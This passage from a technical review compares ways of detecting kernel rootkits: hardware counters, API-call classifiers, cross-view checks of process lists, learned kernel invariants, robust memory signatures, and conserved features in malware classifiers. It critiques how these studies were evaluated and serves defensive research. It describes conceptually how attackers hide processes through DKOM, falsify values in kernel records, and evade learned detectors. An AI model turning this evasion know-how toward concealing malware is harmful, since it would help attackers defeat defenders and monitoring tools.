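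The study also leaves practical problems in detecting hooking rootkits. The software that collected the counts ran on the kernel the rootkit had compromised, so an attacker could have disabled it or changed its results. A working detector would need protected access to the counters. It would also need about 16 of them at once, but the processors could supply only four. Singh and colleagues thought better learning methods might reduce the number needed.

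### Later doubts about counters, and randomised detectors

Researchers have since questioned how well counters detect malware of any kind. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, describe a 2018 study in which Zhou and colleagues identified unrealistic assumptions in earlier experiments. Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers on real machines instead of virtual ones, using programs absent from the training data. Singh and colleagues also tested on programs absent from the training data, but they collected their traces inside a virtual machine with its security measures switched off.

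Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues trained 18 kinds of classifier on 3,700 malicious and 3,700 benign records. A neural network's accuracy fell from 82.3% with 16 counters to 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two. Because the two groups were the same size, 82.3% accuracy means that the false positive rate and the share of missed malware averaged nearly 18%. Given the base-rate problem, even a much lower false positive rate would be too high for practical use.

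An informed attacker can make matters worse. According to the same paper, Islam and colleagues showed that an attacker can reconstruct a counter-based detector from its behaviour, however complex it is, and then alter malware to evade it at little cost in speed. Their proposed defence, called RHMD, switches at random among several different detectors, so that the attacker cannot be sure which one is in use. If the defender uses detector i with probability pᵢ, an altered program z′ escapes with probability

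P(escape) = Σᵢ pᵢ · mᵢ(z′)

where mᵢ(z′) is 1 if detector i misses the program and 0 if it catches it. With three equally likely detectors, a program that evades only one of them escapes a third of the time. To escape every time, it has to evade all three.

The defender can choose the probabilities by treating the contest as a game in which the attacker responds to the defender's choice. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues report that this optimised switching caught more than 45% of the malware, and more than 30% of the evasive malware, that the randomised detector had otherwise missed. These results assume that the attacker does not know exactly how RHMD is built. Islam and colleagues showed that an attacker who does know could in theory evade it, with effort proportional to the number of detectors.

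Choosing at random among several detectors would add no protection against DKOM if all of them rely on counts of execution, because they would all lack the same information.

People who design attacks on counter-based detectors, or defences against those attacks, generally assume that the detector itself works properly. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) simulates single faults, such as one changed bit in a stored number, in detectors of the kind built into hardware. In a decision tree that used four counters, the worst fault reduced the share of malware detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. In a simple linear detector, one changed bit reduced it to zero. About half of the faults in the tree had almost no effect on its error rates, so a defender watching those rates would not notice the damage.

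The faults could come from ageing hardware or from an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply. The simulations show how much damage a fault would do, but not how easily an attacker could cause a particular one. In the decision tree, protecting 16 of 115 components would have cut the largest predicted loss from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points, assuming the protection worked perfectly.

### SeqShield and sequences of API calls

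*SeqShield* (Ghodeshwar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses API calls instead of counters, citing Singh and colleagues' failure to detect DKOM and the high false positive rates that Zhou and colleagues found. API calls are the requests a program makes to Windows for services such as opening a file. The paper argues that even a kernel rootkit normally needs an ordinary program to start it, and that this program's calls may reveal the rootkit.

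Ghodeshwar and colleagues took 40 rootkit samples from public sources and used a tool called MetaMe to rewrite each one ten times in succession, changing the code but keeping its logic. This produced 400 variants. They set 90 aside and combined the other 310 with 300 benign programs. They ran every program in an isolated Windows 7 system and recorded which pairs and triplets of consecutive calls occurred. A random forest trained on 70% of these programs classified the remaining 183 with 97.27% accuracy using pairs, or five errors, and 96.17% using triplets.

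The rewriting makes this figure hard to interpret. MetaMe is meant to preserve what a program does, so variants of one sample should make nearly the same calls. If some variants are in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier can succeed by recognising a rootkit it has already seen. Ghodeshwar and colleagues describe only a 70:30 split of the whole dataset and do not mention keeping each sample's variants in the same set.

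With a random split, almost every test variant would have had a sibling in the training data. For a test variant with five siblings, the probability that all five were also in the test portion is about 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. Most variants probably had more than five, because the 310 came from at most 40 originals. The 97% therefore mainly measures how well the classifier recognises rewritten copies of known rootkits. Recognising these copies is useful against attackers who rewrite their files to avoid signatures, but it is much easier than detecting a new rootkit.

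The 90 variants that Ghodeshwar and colleagues set aside might have been a better test. They could have held back all ten variants of nine samples and kept all ten variants of the other 31, which would fit the numbers, but they do not say whether they did this. The original classifiers detected 77 of the 90 (86%) using pairs and 70 (78%) using triplets. Both rates are clearly lower than the accuracy on the main test set, as one would expect if the variants set aside were less similar to the training data.

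After Ghodeshwar and colleagues reduced the features to the most informative ones, the classifier found 80 of the 90 when it used pairs and all 90 when it used triplets. They appear to have chosen how many features to keep based on performance on the main test set, which tends to inflate later scores on that set. The group of 90 contained no benign programs, so it can't be used to measure how often the reduced classifier would raise false alarms on unfamiliar software. Ghodeshwar and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag ordinary programs that perform privileged operations.

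The study also does not show that SeqShield detects DKOM. Ghodeshwar and colleagues describe DKOM as an advanced technique that motivated their work, but do not identify which of the 40 samples used it or report results by hiding method. The overall accuracy would be about the same whether the dataset contained one DKOM rootkit or none.

SeqShield might still detect a DKOM rootkit that arrives in a conspicuous installer by its API calls, even though the rootkit leaves no trace in the counters later. SeqShield examines a suspicious program while it runs, which may include the period when it is preparing to install a rootkit, whereas Singh and colleagues measured the system only after installation. However, an attacker could change the installer's behaviour without changing the DKOM itself. MetaMe's rewriting does not test this kind of evasion, because it alters a program's code and was not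 designed to alter its calls. If the installer has already run and is gone, SeqShield has nothing to classify, and a defender would have to examine the kernel's data directly.

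## Detecting altered kernel data by comparing records and learning invariants

A defender can check the kernel's list of processes by comparing it with another record that should agree with it, or by testing an invariant, a property of kernel data that holds whenever the system is uncompromised. The defender cannot check the list against a saved copy because the list has no fixed correct version.

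### Comparing two records of the same processes

Cross-view detection gets the same information from two sources and checks whether they disagree. *Automatic Inference and Enforcement of Kernel Data Structure Invariants* (Baliga, Ganapathy and Iftode, 2008) describes an early tool, Strider GhostBuster, that compared what ordinary programs could see with the kernel's own records. This comparison can expose a hooking rootkit, but after DKOM both views can be false in the same way, so the defender has to compare two records within the kernel.

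Suppose a computer has six processes, A to F. Let R be the reporting list, which task managers use, and let S be the scheduler's list of processes that are running or ready to run. On a clean system, every process in S is also in R:

S ⊆ R

The reverse need not hold, because a process may be waiting for a key press or for data from a disk. If only B and F are ready to run, then

R = {A, B, C, D, E, F}, S = {B, F}, S − R = ∅

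where S − R is the set of processes in S but not in R. An intruder now removes F from the reporting list but leaves it on the scheduler's list so that it keeps running:

R = {A, B, C, D, E}, S = {B, F}, S − R = {F}

The comparison shows which process is missing. A stricter rule requiring the two lists to be identical would have raised a false alarm before the intrusion, because A, C, D and E were waiting.

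The comparison fails if F happens to be waiting when the detector looks. S is then {B}, and S − R is empty. Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, who built a detector of this kind in 2006, pointed out a similar weakness in their own rule. It checked only the process that was using the processor at that moment, so the detector might need many snapshots, or copies of memory taken at one moment, before it caught a hidden process. If the process uses the processor for a fraction q of the time and the n snapshots are independent, then

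P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a process that is active 5% of the time, 20 snapshots give a 64% chance of detection, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. A process that is almost always idle could stay hidden much longer.

Petroni and colleagues suggested comparing the reporting list with all the kernel's queues, including those for waiting processes. In the example, these queues together contain all six processes, so the comparison reveals F whether or not it is active. This comparison requires a more detailed description of the kernel, and their example used the simpler rule.

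Comparing records can also cause false alarms if the records come from different moments. A process that starts after the detector reads R but before it reads S looks like a hidden one. Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues explain in *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (2026) that copies of a running machine's memory often contain such contradictions, including threads that refer to processes absent from the process list. They cite a 2024 study by Ottmann and colleagues, which found some inconsistency in almost half of the usable memory copies from a running Linux system. A detector can reduce these false alarms by checking again, since a new process should soon appear in both R and S, or avoid them by pausing the machine while it reads.

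### Rules written by experts

In Petroni and colleagues' system, an expert describes the relevant kernel data, groups it into sets, and states the constraints that must hold between the sets. A compiler turns this description into checks. A monitor runs the checks by reading the machine's memory through an expansion card, without relying on the kernel.

They wrote one set of rules to detect hidden processes in Linux and another to protect the saved access decisions of SELinux, a security module that restricts what each process may do. SELinux saves recent decisions to avoid looking them up again, and an intruder who alters one can gain extra privileges without changing the policy. The saved decisions change constantly, so a defender can't check them against a fixed copy. But the policy seldom changes, so a defender can use a checksum to detect changes to it and then check each saved decision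 against the policy. The detector caught the test attacks in both cases.

Each such rule covers a class of attacks. Any rootkit that removes a process from R but leaves it in S violates S ⊆ R. However, an expert has to think of the rule first. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could exploit details the description left out, leading to an arms race between attackers and rule writers. They hoped to avoid this by starting from a general policy, such as a ban on hidden runnable processes, and working out from the kernel's source code which data must agree.

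Baliga and colleagues doubted that experts could find all the rules by hand. The kernel maintains several hundred kinds of data structure, and an expert may miss a relationship or fail to see how a rootkit could exploit it.

### Rules learned from a clean system

Baliga and colleagues' detector, Gibraltar, learns its rules from snapshots of a clean machine. It runs on a separate computer and fetches the target's memory through a network card while the target keeps running.

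The fetched memory is only a series of bytes, so Gibraltar first has to reconstruct the kernel's data. It starts from objects whose locations are fixed and uses descriptions of 1,292 data types, extracted from the kernel's source code, to find pointers to other objects. It then follows those pointers until it finds nothing new. Linked lists were ambiguous, so Baliga and colleagues had to add 163 annotations by hand. Memory could change while Gibraltar was reading it, so some pointers led to objects that no longer existed. To avoid endlessly interpreting meaningless data, Gibraltar stopped at 150,000 objects, compared with the 40,000 to 65,000 in an idle kernel.

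To find invariants, Baliga and colleagues adapted Daikon, a tool that infers properties of ordinary programs from their behavior as they run. Daikon fills in the blanks in general statements, called templates, and keeps each completed statement that is true in all the training data. Baliga and colleagues reported results for five of its 75 templates. The table shows how many invariants Gibraltar learned from each of the five. It also gives a rough count, calculated from the published error rates, of the invariants that harmless programs later violated.

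| Template | What must remain true | Invariants learned | Violated by harmless programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | A value is always one of a fixed set | 644,044 | 4,600 |
| Non-zero | A value is never zero | 49,324 | 90 |
| Bounds | A value stays above or below a limit | 17,296 | 0 |
| Length | A list always has the same number of entries | 4,696 | 30 |
| Subset | Every entry in one list is also in another | 3,580 | 0 |

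One of the subset invariants was S ⊆ R, the rule that Petroni and colleagues' expert had to write by hand.

Gibraltar learned from 15 snapshots of a machine running a benchmark that exercises many parts of the kernel. It took about 25 minutes to collect the snapshots and 31 minutes to infer 718,940 invariants. Only about 40,600 of these remained valid after a reboot. Many of the others referred to objects by their position in the kernel's lists, which changes when the machine restarts. Gibraltar must therefore relearn most of its invariants after each reboot, although it can enforce the persistent ones in the meantime.

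The machine must be clean during the initial training. If a hidden process appeared in S in any training snapshot, S ⊆ R would be false in that snapshot, and Gibraltar would discard the rule without raising an alarm.

During enforcement, Gibraltar keeps taking snapshots and raises an alarm when one violates an invariant. It detected all 20 rootkits in the test, taking between 15 and 132 seconds, with an average of about 20. The time depended mainly on how many objects it had to check. Reading the memory slowed the target by less than 0.5%.

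Sixteen of the 20 rootkits changed the addresses of kernel functions. Each violated an invariant that some value stays constant, and Baliga and colleagues noted that an existing tool could detect these attacks too. The other four changed only other kinds of data, and just one of those hid a process, which violated S ⊆ R. The perfect score therefore includes only one test of the kind of DKOM that the hardware counters missed, and that test ran on Linux 2.4.20, which was already old in 2008.

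### A false positive rate that counts rules

Baliga and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.65%. They calculated it over invariants instead of events, as the share that harmless activity violated:

0.65% × 718,940 ≈ 4,700

These violations occurred during a 42-minute test, at a rate of about 110 violated invariants a minute. During the test, the machine copied and compiled the Linux source code, downloaded eight videos and ran a file-system benchmark while someone edited a document. If each violation had produced a separate alert, this one computer would have generated about a fifth as many alerts during the test as the supercomputing centre in Yang, Chen and colleagues' study received on one of its quietest days.

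The burden on an administrator could be smaller if software grouped the alerts, because one harmless event can violate many invariants. It could also be larger if Gibraltar repeated each alert at every snapshot. The 0.65% figure doesn't account for either possibility. If any violation counts as an alarm for the whole machine, the harmless test also raised an alarm, so catching all 20 rootkits does not by itself distinguish Gibraltar from a detector that always raises one. The detections are stronger evidence than that only because Baliga and colleagues traced each one to an invariant that the attack had broken.

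Part of the problem is probably that 15 snapshots are too few to distinguish a real rule from a coincidence. If a property fails in 5% of normal snapshots and the snapshots are independent, the chance that it holds in all 15 is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

so Gibraltar would learn it as an invariant almost half the time. With 100 snapshots, the chance falls to 0.6%. The training benchmark also differed from the activities in the test, so some normal behaviour was new to Gibraltar.

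Membership invariants accounted for about 97% of the errors, while none of the 3,580 subset invariants failed. A detector that used only subset invariants would have caught the hidden process with no false alarms in this test. However, it would have missed the 18 rootkits that Gibraltar detected through membership invariants and the one that changed the length of a list.

Another option is to enforce only the 40,600 persistent invariants, since every rootkit in the test violated at least one of them. Baliga and colleagues do not report how many of the false alarms came from this group. At the overall rate, it would have produced about 260 in 42 minutes, which is still a lot, but invariants that hold across reboots may be less likely to fail during normal use.

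### What knowing the templates gives an attacker

As in Wagner and Soto's analysis of system calls, an attacker can evade the detector only if some kernel state achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies every learned invariant. In Gibraltar's test, 20 existing attacks led to states that violated at least one invariant. None of those attacks was adaptive, so the test gives little information about whether an attacker who knew the design could have reached the same goals without violating any.

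An attacker who knows the templates knows what kinds of change the detector cannot recognise. A bounds invariant accepts any value within the limits, including one the attacker chose. A non-zero invariant excludes only zero. A relationship among three quantities does not fit any of the five templates, so Gibraltar would not learn it even if it held in every snapshot. The attacker may also be able to predict many of the invariants by training a copy of Gibraltar on the same kernel version, much as Wagner and Soto's attacker could predict a database of normal system calls.

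Baliga and colleagues acknowledged that other rootkits might require new templates, which a defender can add to Daikon. Each new template can make K smaller, but it also creates more chances for the software to record a coincidence as a rule.

An attacker who knows a detector's rule cannot always evade detection. If the detector checks that every process in S is also in R (S ⊆ R), the attacker can pass the check by putting the hidden process back in R, but task managers will then show it. The attacker can also pass by removing the process from S, but the process will then be unable to run.

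### Classifiers trained on memory images

Gibraltar raises an alarm when any one rule fails. A classifier combines many measurements from a memory image, which is a copy of all or most of a computer's memory. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Based Model for the Detection of Rootkits* (2023) describes an experiment with 400 rootkit samples and 400 benign ones. The researchers ran each rootkit in a Windows 11 virtual machine, copied the memory and extracted 53 features with Volatility, a tool for analysing memory images. The features included the numbers of processes, open files, drivers and network connections. After dropping six features, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 75% of the data and tested them on the rest.

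A support vector machine did best, with 96.2% accuracy. It found 94% of the rootkits, and 99% of its alarms were correct. A neural network designed for sequences reached only 85.8% accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the small dataset. The support vector machine raised roughly one false alarm on about 100 benign test records, too small a sample to show whether its false positive rate is low enough for everyday use.

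The features are a more serious problem for detecting DKOM. All five process features come from the Volatility command that walks the reporting list, the list that DKOM falsifies. Removing one process from this list changes the features just as closing a program would. None of the features compares the list with another record. The classifier might still recognise a DKOM rootkit from other traces, such as an extra driver. But the results do not distinguish between hiding methods, so the 96.2% is not evidence that the classifier can find a hidden process.

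A classifier could use cross-view detection by taking the number of processes in S − R as a feature. That number should be 0 on a clean system and at least 1 when an active process is missing from the reporting list. *Characteristic Features of the Kernel-level Rootkit for Learning-based Detection Model Training* (Nadim, Lee and Akopian, 2021) proposes training classifiers on a combination of memory-image features, cross-view comparisons and integrity checks.

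High accuracy can also come from how researchers put a dataset together. The 2023 paper compares its result with that of an earlier memory-based classifier, which reached 96.5% accuracy on 10,500 rootkit records and 2,600 benign ones. Labelling every record in that dataset as a rootkit would have given 80% accuracy.

Chudasama and colleagues found a less obvious problem in CIC-MalMem-2022, a public dataset of 58,596 records, half of them benign. They reproduced the accuracy of about 99% that others had reported. But a single feature describing the machine's general population, presumably a count of something like processes or services, separated benign from malicious records with an area under the ROC curve of 0.997, even on malware families left out of training. A classifier may therefore be recognising differences between the machines or recording sessions rather than the malware.

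The benign labels are also uncertain. In most malware datasets, "benign" means that researchers made the copy before running any malware, not that anyone checked the machine. When Chudasama and colleagues applied a fixed set of warning rules to another collection, the rules flagged every supposedly clean image. The machines were not necessarily infected, because security products and other legitimate software leave many of the same signs as malware. But a classifier's accuracy on such data measures agreement with the labels, which may differ from the true state of the machines. The assumption of a clean system was better founded for Gibraltar, whose designers intended it to learn from an uncompromised machine, such as one with a newly installed kernel.

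### Watching from outside the kernel

Good rules or a good classifier help little if a rootkit can change the detector, as it could have changed the counter software in Singh and colleagues' study. In their survey, Nadim and colleagues report that this is why detectors running beneath the operating system have gained popularity over those inside it. They also report that detectors on separate hardware perform well but are expensive.

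Gibraltar ran on a separate computer, out of the rootkit's reach, but the card that supplied its data was a possible weak point. Baliga and colleagues acknowledged earlier research showing that attackers could get around this way of reading memory, but argued that Gibraltar could work with any secure source of memory contents, including a hypervisor. The code released with *Detecting Kernel-level Rootkits using Data Structure Invariants* (Baliga, Ganapathy and Iftode, 2011), a longer account of the system, is a version for the Xen hypervisor.

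*JoKER* (Guri, Poliak and colleagues, 2015) uses the debugging connection on a phone's circuit board. The system stops the phone's processor with a single command, so a rootkit has no time to restore the original data, and then uses another computer to read the phone's memory. It compares the kernel's process list with the process records in the part of memory from which the kernel allocates such objects. Guri and colleagues wrote five test rootkits, including one that removed a process from the list, for two Samsung phones, and report that the system detects altered kernel objects. Because the system requires a wired connection to the circuit board, it is more suitable for examining a suspicious phone than for monitoring one in daily use.

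Cloud computing has made it harder to choose where to put the observer. Some customers now use confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects even from the cloud company's hypervisor. This keeps a dishonest or compromised provider from reading the customer's data, but it also keeps the hypervisor from looking for rootkits. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the observer in a small trusted layer of software that manages confidential machines on Arm processors. Neither the hypervisor nor the customer's operating system can alter this layer.

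RealmEye freezes the virtual machine during each scan, so the data cannot change between readings. It can also choose its own scan times, because a malicious hypervisor that knew when a scan was coming could warn a rootkit, which could restore the normal data until the scan was over.

Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, a publicly available Linux rootkit. When Diamorphine hid a process, the standard tools inside the virtual machine no longer showed it, but it still appeared in the list that RealmEye read from memory. A separate check found the two entries that Diamorphine had changed in the system-call table. RealmEye raised no false alarms on the clean system. They ran the tests in a simulator because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available.

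The test did not include DKOM. Diamorphine hides a process by hooking the system call that lists directory contents, but leaves the kernel's process list intact. RealmEye read that list directly and so found the process. If a rootkit had removed the process from the list, the process would have been missing from RealmEye's results too, and the system-call table would have looked normal. Qu and colleagues attribute the detection to the limits of Diamorphine's method.

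RealmEye's position protects the observer and ensures that it reads the actual contents of memory, but the process list stored there may be false. RealmEye has the access needed to compare that list with the scheduler's queues, but Qu and colleagues did not test this comparison.

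## Choosing features the attacker cannot change without breaking the system

A process that a rootkit has removed from the kernel's process list still has a record in memory, because the kernel needs that record to run it. A defender can therefore ignore the list and search all of memory for anything that looks like a process record. *From RAM to revelation* (2026) describes one version of this search as among the most powerful techniques in memory forensics, the examination of memory images for evidence.

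The scanner recognises a record by its signature, which here means a set of tests on the record's contents and not a pattern taken from a known attack. With cᵢ(r) for the i-th test on a piece of memory r, the scanner reports a record if

c₁(r) and c₂(r) and … and cₖ(r)

all hold. An attacker who can write to kernel memory only has to make one test fail. Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures*, report that Walters and Petroni had already hidden a process from every known signature by changing a single bit. The bit was normally constant, which made it look like a good feature, but the process ran just as well without the usual value.

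A feature is useful against an informed attacker only if changing it destroys something the attacker needs. In the notation used earlier, H(z) contains every action with the same harmful effect as z. If every member of H(z) passes every test, the evading set E(z) is empty. Adding a weak test to a strong signature makes evasion easier, because the attacker can then evade detection by failing the weak test alone.

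The defender still needs a fair number of tests. Suppose each one checks whether a value is a multiple of 8 and lies in the upper half of the address range. Random data passes such a test one time in 16. A scanner that examines every eighth byte of a 512 MB memory covers about 67 million positions, so a single test would give about 4 million false matches, while requiring a position to pass eight independent tests would give about 0.02. Real memory contains many such values, so the true numbers would be higher.

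There is some reason to expect that enough strong features exist. Attackers can rewrite a virus almost freely, but Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues point out that the kernel's code determines the format of kernel records, so an attacker can change a record only in ways that code can still handle.

### Testing what the kernel depends on

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for defenders and applied it to the 221-field process record in Windows XP. They assumed an attacker who can read and change any kernel data but cannot alter the kernel's existing code.

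Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues first identified which fields of the record Windows uses. A hypervisor marked the memory containing the record as missing, so every access caused an error, which the hypervisor logged before letting the access go ahead. They did this for 20 programs, including browsers, games, antivirus tools and a web server, and used each for at least five minutes. Windows never accessed 32 of the fields. It accessed 117 for only some of the programs and 72 for all 20. They kept only the 72, since an attacker might be able to write a program that never makes Windows use one of the others.

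The kernel can use a field without depending on its value, as when it updates a statistic that nothing else reads. In the second step, the researchers therefore altered each of the 72 fields to see whether the system still worked. They tried four kinds of replacement: zeros, random bytes, random values of the right type, and values of the kind found in other valid records. They tested each kind five times per field, for a total of 72 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 tests. The process they altered ran a small program that waited for a network connection, created a file and exited. After each change, they let the virtual machine run for 30 seconds, checked whether it still responded and whether the program had done its work, and then restored the machine to its earlier state.

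Five fields caused a failure in all 20 of their tests, and another 12 did so in more than half. But 29 fields never caused a failure, although Windows had accessed them for every program. A defender who had stopped after the first step would have accepted many weak features.

In the third step, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues produced the signature. They collected the values of the 15 strongest fields from 184 processes in four clean memory images. Software then looked for properties that the values shared, such as being constant or being multiples of some power of two, much as Gibraltar filled in its templates.

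PTFinder, an existing scanner with hand-chosen features, did badly on the same tests. Windows never accessed three of PTFinder's nine features and accessed four others for only some programs. The remaining two resisted evasion, but deleting the other seven would not fix the scanner, because two features are too few to avoid matching random memory.

The detection test was much smaller than the alteration test. On two reference images from NIST, the new scanner, PTFinder and a scanner from the Volatility toolkit all found every process with no false positives. On a third image, a modified version of the FU rootkit had removed a process from the list and altered features that the older scanners relied on. Only the new scanner found that process. Because this test involved one hidden process and a rootkit built to evade the older scanners, it is weak evidence that the new signature would withstand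 an attack designed against it. The 1,440 alterations are better evidence because they imitate what such an attacker would try.

The new scanner missed the records of some ended processes that the older scanners found. When a process exits, Windows clears two of the 15 values the scanner tests, and the training data contained only running processes. Without those two tests, the scanner found the ended processes too and still raised no false positives.

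### How far the alteration tests can be trusted

The tests can misjudge a field in two ways. If a change causes a crash only after the 30 seconds are up, the defender discards a field that was in fact strong, which makes the signature less precise but does not let in a weak feature. The much more serious mistake is to call a field strong because every tested value caused a failure, when some untested value would not have. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues acknowledged this problem but could not rule it out by brute force, because trying every value of one 32-bit field at five seconds a test would take more than 680 years.

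Whether a feature counts as "strong" also depends on what the test program had to do. An attacker whose malware needs fewer of the kernel's services might tolerate damage that stopped the test program, and H(z) is wider for such an attacker. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made the related point that malware does not have to work perfectly on every machine, and its author may accept some failures in exchange for stealth.

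One result suggested that a scanner could find a record but read false data from it. Changing one field caused a failure in all 15 tests with zeros or random values, but in only one of five with the kind of values found in other valid records. Such a replacement would normally still pass the signature's test, because real records contain similar values.

### Signatures made from the links between records

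Many kernel records contain pointers to other records. In 2011, Lin, Rhee and colleagues, in *SigGraph*, proposed recognising a record by this pattern of links instead of by the values it contains. If a record of type T has pointers at positions f₁ to fₙ, leading to records of types t₁ to tₙ, then

S_T(x) holds if S_t₁(∗(x + f₁)) and … and S_tₙ(∗(x + fₙ)) hold

where S_T(x) means that a record of type T starts at address x, and ∗(x + f) is the address stored f bytes after x. The scanner applies the same rule to each record it reaches, so the signature becomes a small graph. It doesn't have to reach x from any list, which is why removing the record from a list does not hide it.

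Two types of record can have identical patterns of pointers, however far the scanner follows them. In one Linux kernel with 11,800 types, 4,882 contained pointers, and 4,305 of those had a unique signature. The method therefore covers a little over a third of all types. Lin and colleagues found that most of the types with pointers but no unique signature were rarely used or of little interest to investigators.

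Lin and colleagues compared SigGraph with value-based signatures on 23 important types of record. If leftover records that the kernel has freed do not count as errors, SigGraph identified 20 types perfectly and the value-based signatures identified nine. For one type, the value-based signature reported 10,591 records when there were 10. Their value-based version excluded unused fields but skipped the alteration tests, so the comparison did not fully test the 2009 method. For process records, the type that matters most for hidden processes, both approaches found all 88 with no errors.

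SigGraph's more distinctive advantage is that it can tolerate damage to some of the pointers. A Linux process record had 38 usable pointers. Lin and colleagues left out each one in turn, then each of the 703 possible pairs, and could always construct another unique signature from the rest. With only one pointer left, they succeeded in 4 of 38 cases. An attacker would have to corrupt many pointers at once. Lin and colleagues also argued that changing a pointer is more likely to crash the kernel than changing most other values, but they inferred this from how often kernel functions use the fields and did not run alteration tests.

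Comparing SigGraph's results with the output of ordinary system tools exposed all eight real rootkits in the test. A simpler program that started from known locations and followed pointers exposed four. SigGraph is slower, though. It scanned 256 MB for process records in under a minute but took about 15 minutes for one type of record with a deep signature.

A learned detector can combine both kinds of evidence. In *DeepMem*, Song, Yin and colleagues trained a graph neural network to recognise kernel records from their contents and links. They report precision and recall above 99.5% for important types, including process records. They observe that removing weak fields from a signature will probably increase its false positives, whereas their network weighs all the evidence and can tolerate some altered bytes. The network found records that rootkits had hidden from Volatility. However, the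 training does not restrict it to features that an attacker cannot change, so its tolerance needs to be measured against each new attack.

### False values in genuine records

Prakash, Venkataramani and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2013 in *Manipulating Semantic Values in Kernel Data Structures*. An attacker might leave a record where it is and falsify its semantic values, which investigators use to identify a process, file or network connection.

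The researchers selected 45 semantic values in Windows XP and 41 in Ubuntu Linux and changed each one in three tests, for 258 tests in all. In one of the three, they also changed every copy of the value they could find elsewhere in the kernel. After each change, they watched for trouble for three minutes while a test program used files, the network and other services. When they changed only the selected values and not the copies, the systems tolerated every change to 68 of the 86, some changes to three, and no change to the other 15.

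The kernel depends on the 15 values that attackers could not change without breaking something. Nine of them belonged to network connections, including the addresses and port numbers at each end, and changing one broke the connection at once. Many of the values that attackers could change were descriptive information that the kernel stores but does not act on, even though people and security tools often read it first.

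Checking a value against its copies helped very little. Of the 24 values for which Prakash and colleagues list copies, eight belonged to groups that an attacker could not change together without causing a failure. In six of those cases, the original value already resisted change on its own, so the comparison protected only two more values, both in Windows. For each of these two, one of the copies resisted change, so a tool could read that copy instead of comparing them all.

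Prakash and colleagues then wrote a test rootkit that falsified the changeable values and the copies they had found of them for real malware on Windows XP. The malware ran for more than three hours without a crash. The rootkit misled all seven tools they tried, including Windows Task Manager, two kinds of Volatility tool and both types of robust signature.

The two robust signatures failed in different ways. SigGraph, in a version that the researchers had adapted for Windows, still found the process record, but the information it extracted was false. The value-based scanner missed the record altogether because a check meant to discard the records of ended processes relied on a value that the rootkit had falsified. That value is not among the 15 strong features that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2009. The scanner's failure therefore shows that one weak test can make a signature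 fail, but it does not show that an attacker can change those 15 features.

### Finding a record and trusting what it contains

The 2013 results show that a defender can find a process record without knowing the truth about the process, but they do not rule out that some features are good enough to find the record. *On the Trustworthiness of Memory Analysis*, a longer account that Prakash and colleagues published in 2015, likewise holds that robust signatures identify hidden objects with more confidence but that the values inside those objects remain in question.

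Cross-view detection can work without trusting what a record contains. If a scan finds a live record that is missing from the process list, something is hidden. To identify the program or work out what it has done, the defender needs evidence that the attacker could not change, such as the addresses of a live network connection, or evidence from outside the machine.

An attacker can also leave the process on the process list and falsify its details. The malware in the 2013 test was evidently still on the list, because tools that walk the list displayed it with false details. Comparing the list with the scan would then reveal no discrepancy. A better method of finding records would not help either, because the falsified contents make the process resemble an ordinary one.

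Signatures also do not prevent an attacker from adding fake records. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues accepted that copies of real records would match their signature even though the kernel was not tracking them. Lin and colleagues thought this attack would be harder against SigGraph, because the attacker would have to forge several records and link them correctly. Each fake would look like a hidden process, and a large number of fakes could make the real one hard to find. The fakes would also reveal that someone had tampered with the kernel, which a stealthy intruder would rather avoid.

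Both studies used old operating systems, and the fields will differ in current ones. The procedure of altering a value and seeing what fails should still work, but a defender has to repeat it for each operating system version.

### Conserved features in malware classifiers

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the same kind of feature in malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it by itself without breaking the malicious function. They found very few in the three classifiers they studied: 8 of 6,087 features in SL2013 and 7 of 961 in Hidost, which both classify files by how their parts are arranged, and 4 of 135 in a version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is present.

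When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to reduce SL2013 to its eight most useful features, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. A feature can separate malware from benign files merely because attackers have been careless, for instance by leaving out the author's name, while a conserved feature may be common in both groups and so does little to distinguish them.

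*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) proposes a partial check for this problem. An expert examines the features a classifier relies on most and decides whether they reflect what the program does or are only artefacts. This would expose a classifier that relies on the absence of an author's name, but attackers may still find it easy to imitate a feature that reflects real behaviour.

Tong and colleagues tested mainly with EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, then runs the result to check that it still behaves maliciously. EvadeML never evaded a classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features. But at a threshold giving a 4% false positive rate, the classifier missed 11% of unaltered malware, and both error rates are too high for everyday use.

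The robustness of conserved features depended on how the software measured them. In another attack, Tong and colleagues wrote some keywords in an equivalent form that PDFRate's feature extractor did not recognise. The malicious content was still in the file, but the extractor no longer recorded it, and the classifier that used only conserved features caught none of the altered files. A defender also has to make sure that the extractor still records a conserved feature when an attacker writes it in a different form.

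Conserved features were more useful as a limit on the simulated attacker in adversarial training. With f(x) as the classifier's score, x_M as the original malicious file's features and c as a penalty for changing them, the simulated attacker looks for

min over x of f(x) + λ · c(x_M, x), with xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the final condition, the simulated attacker can "evade" detection by deleting the very thing that makes the file malicious. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed.

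| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None against evasion | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacker may change any feature | 62% | 70% |
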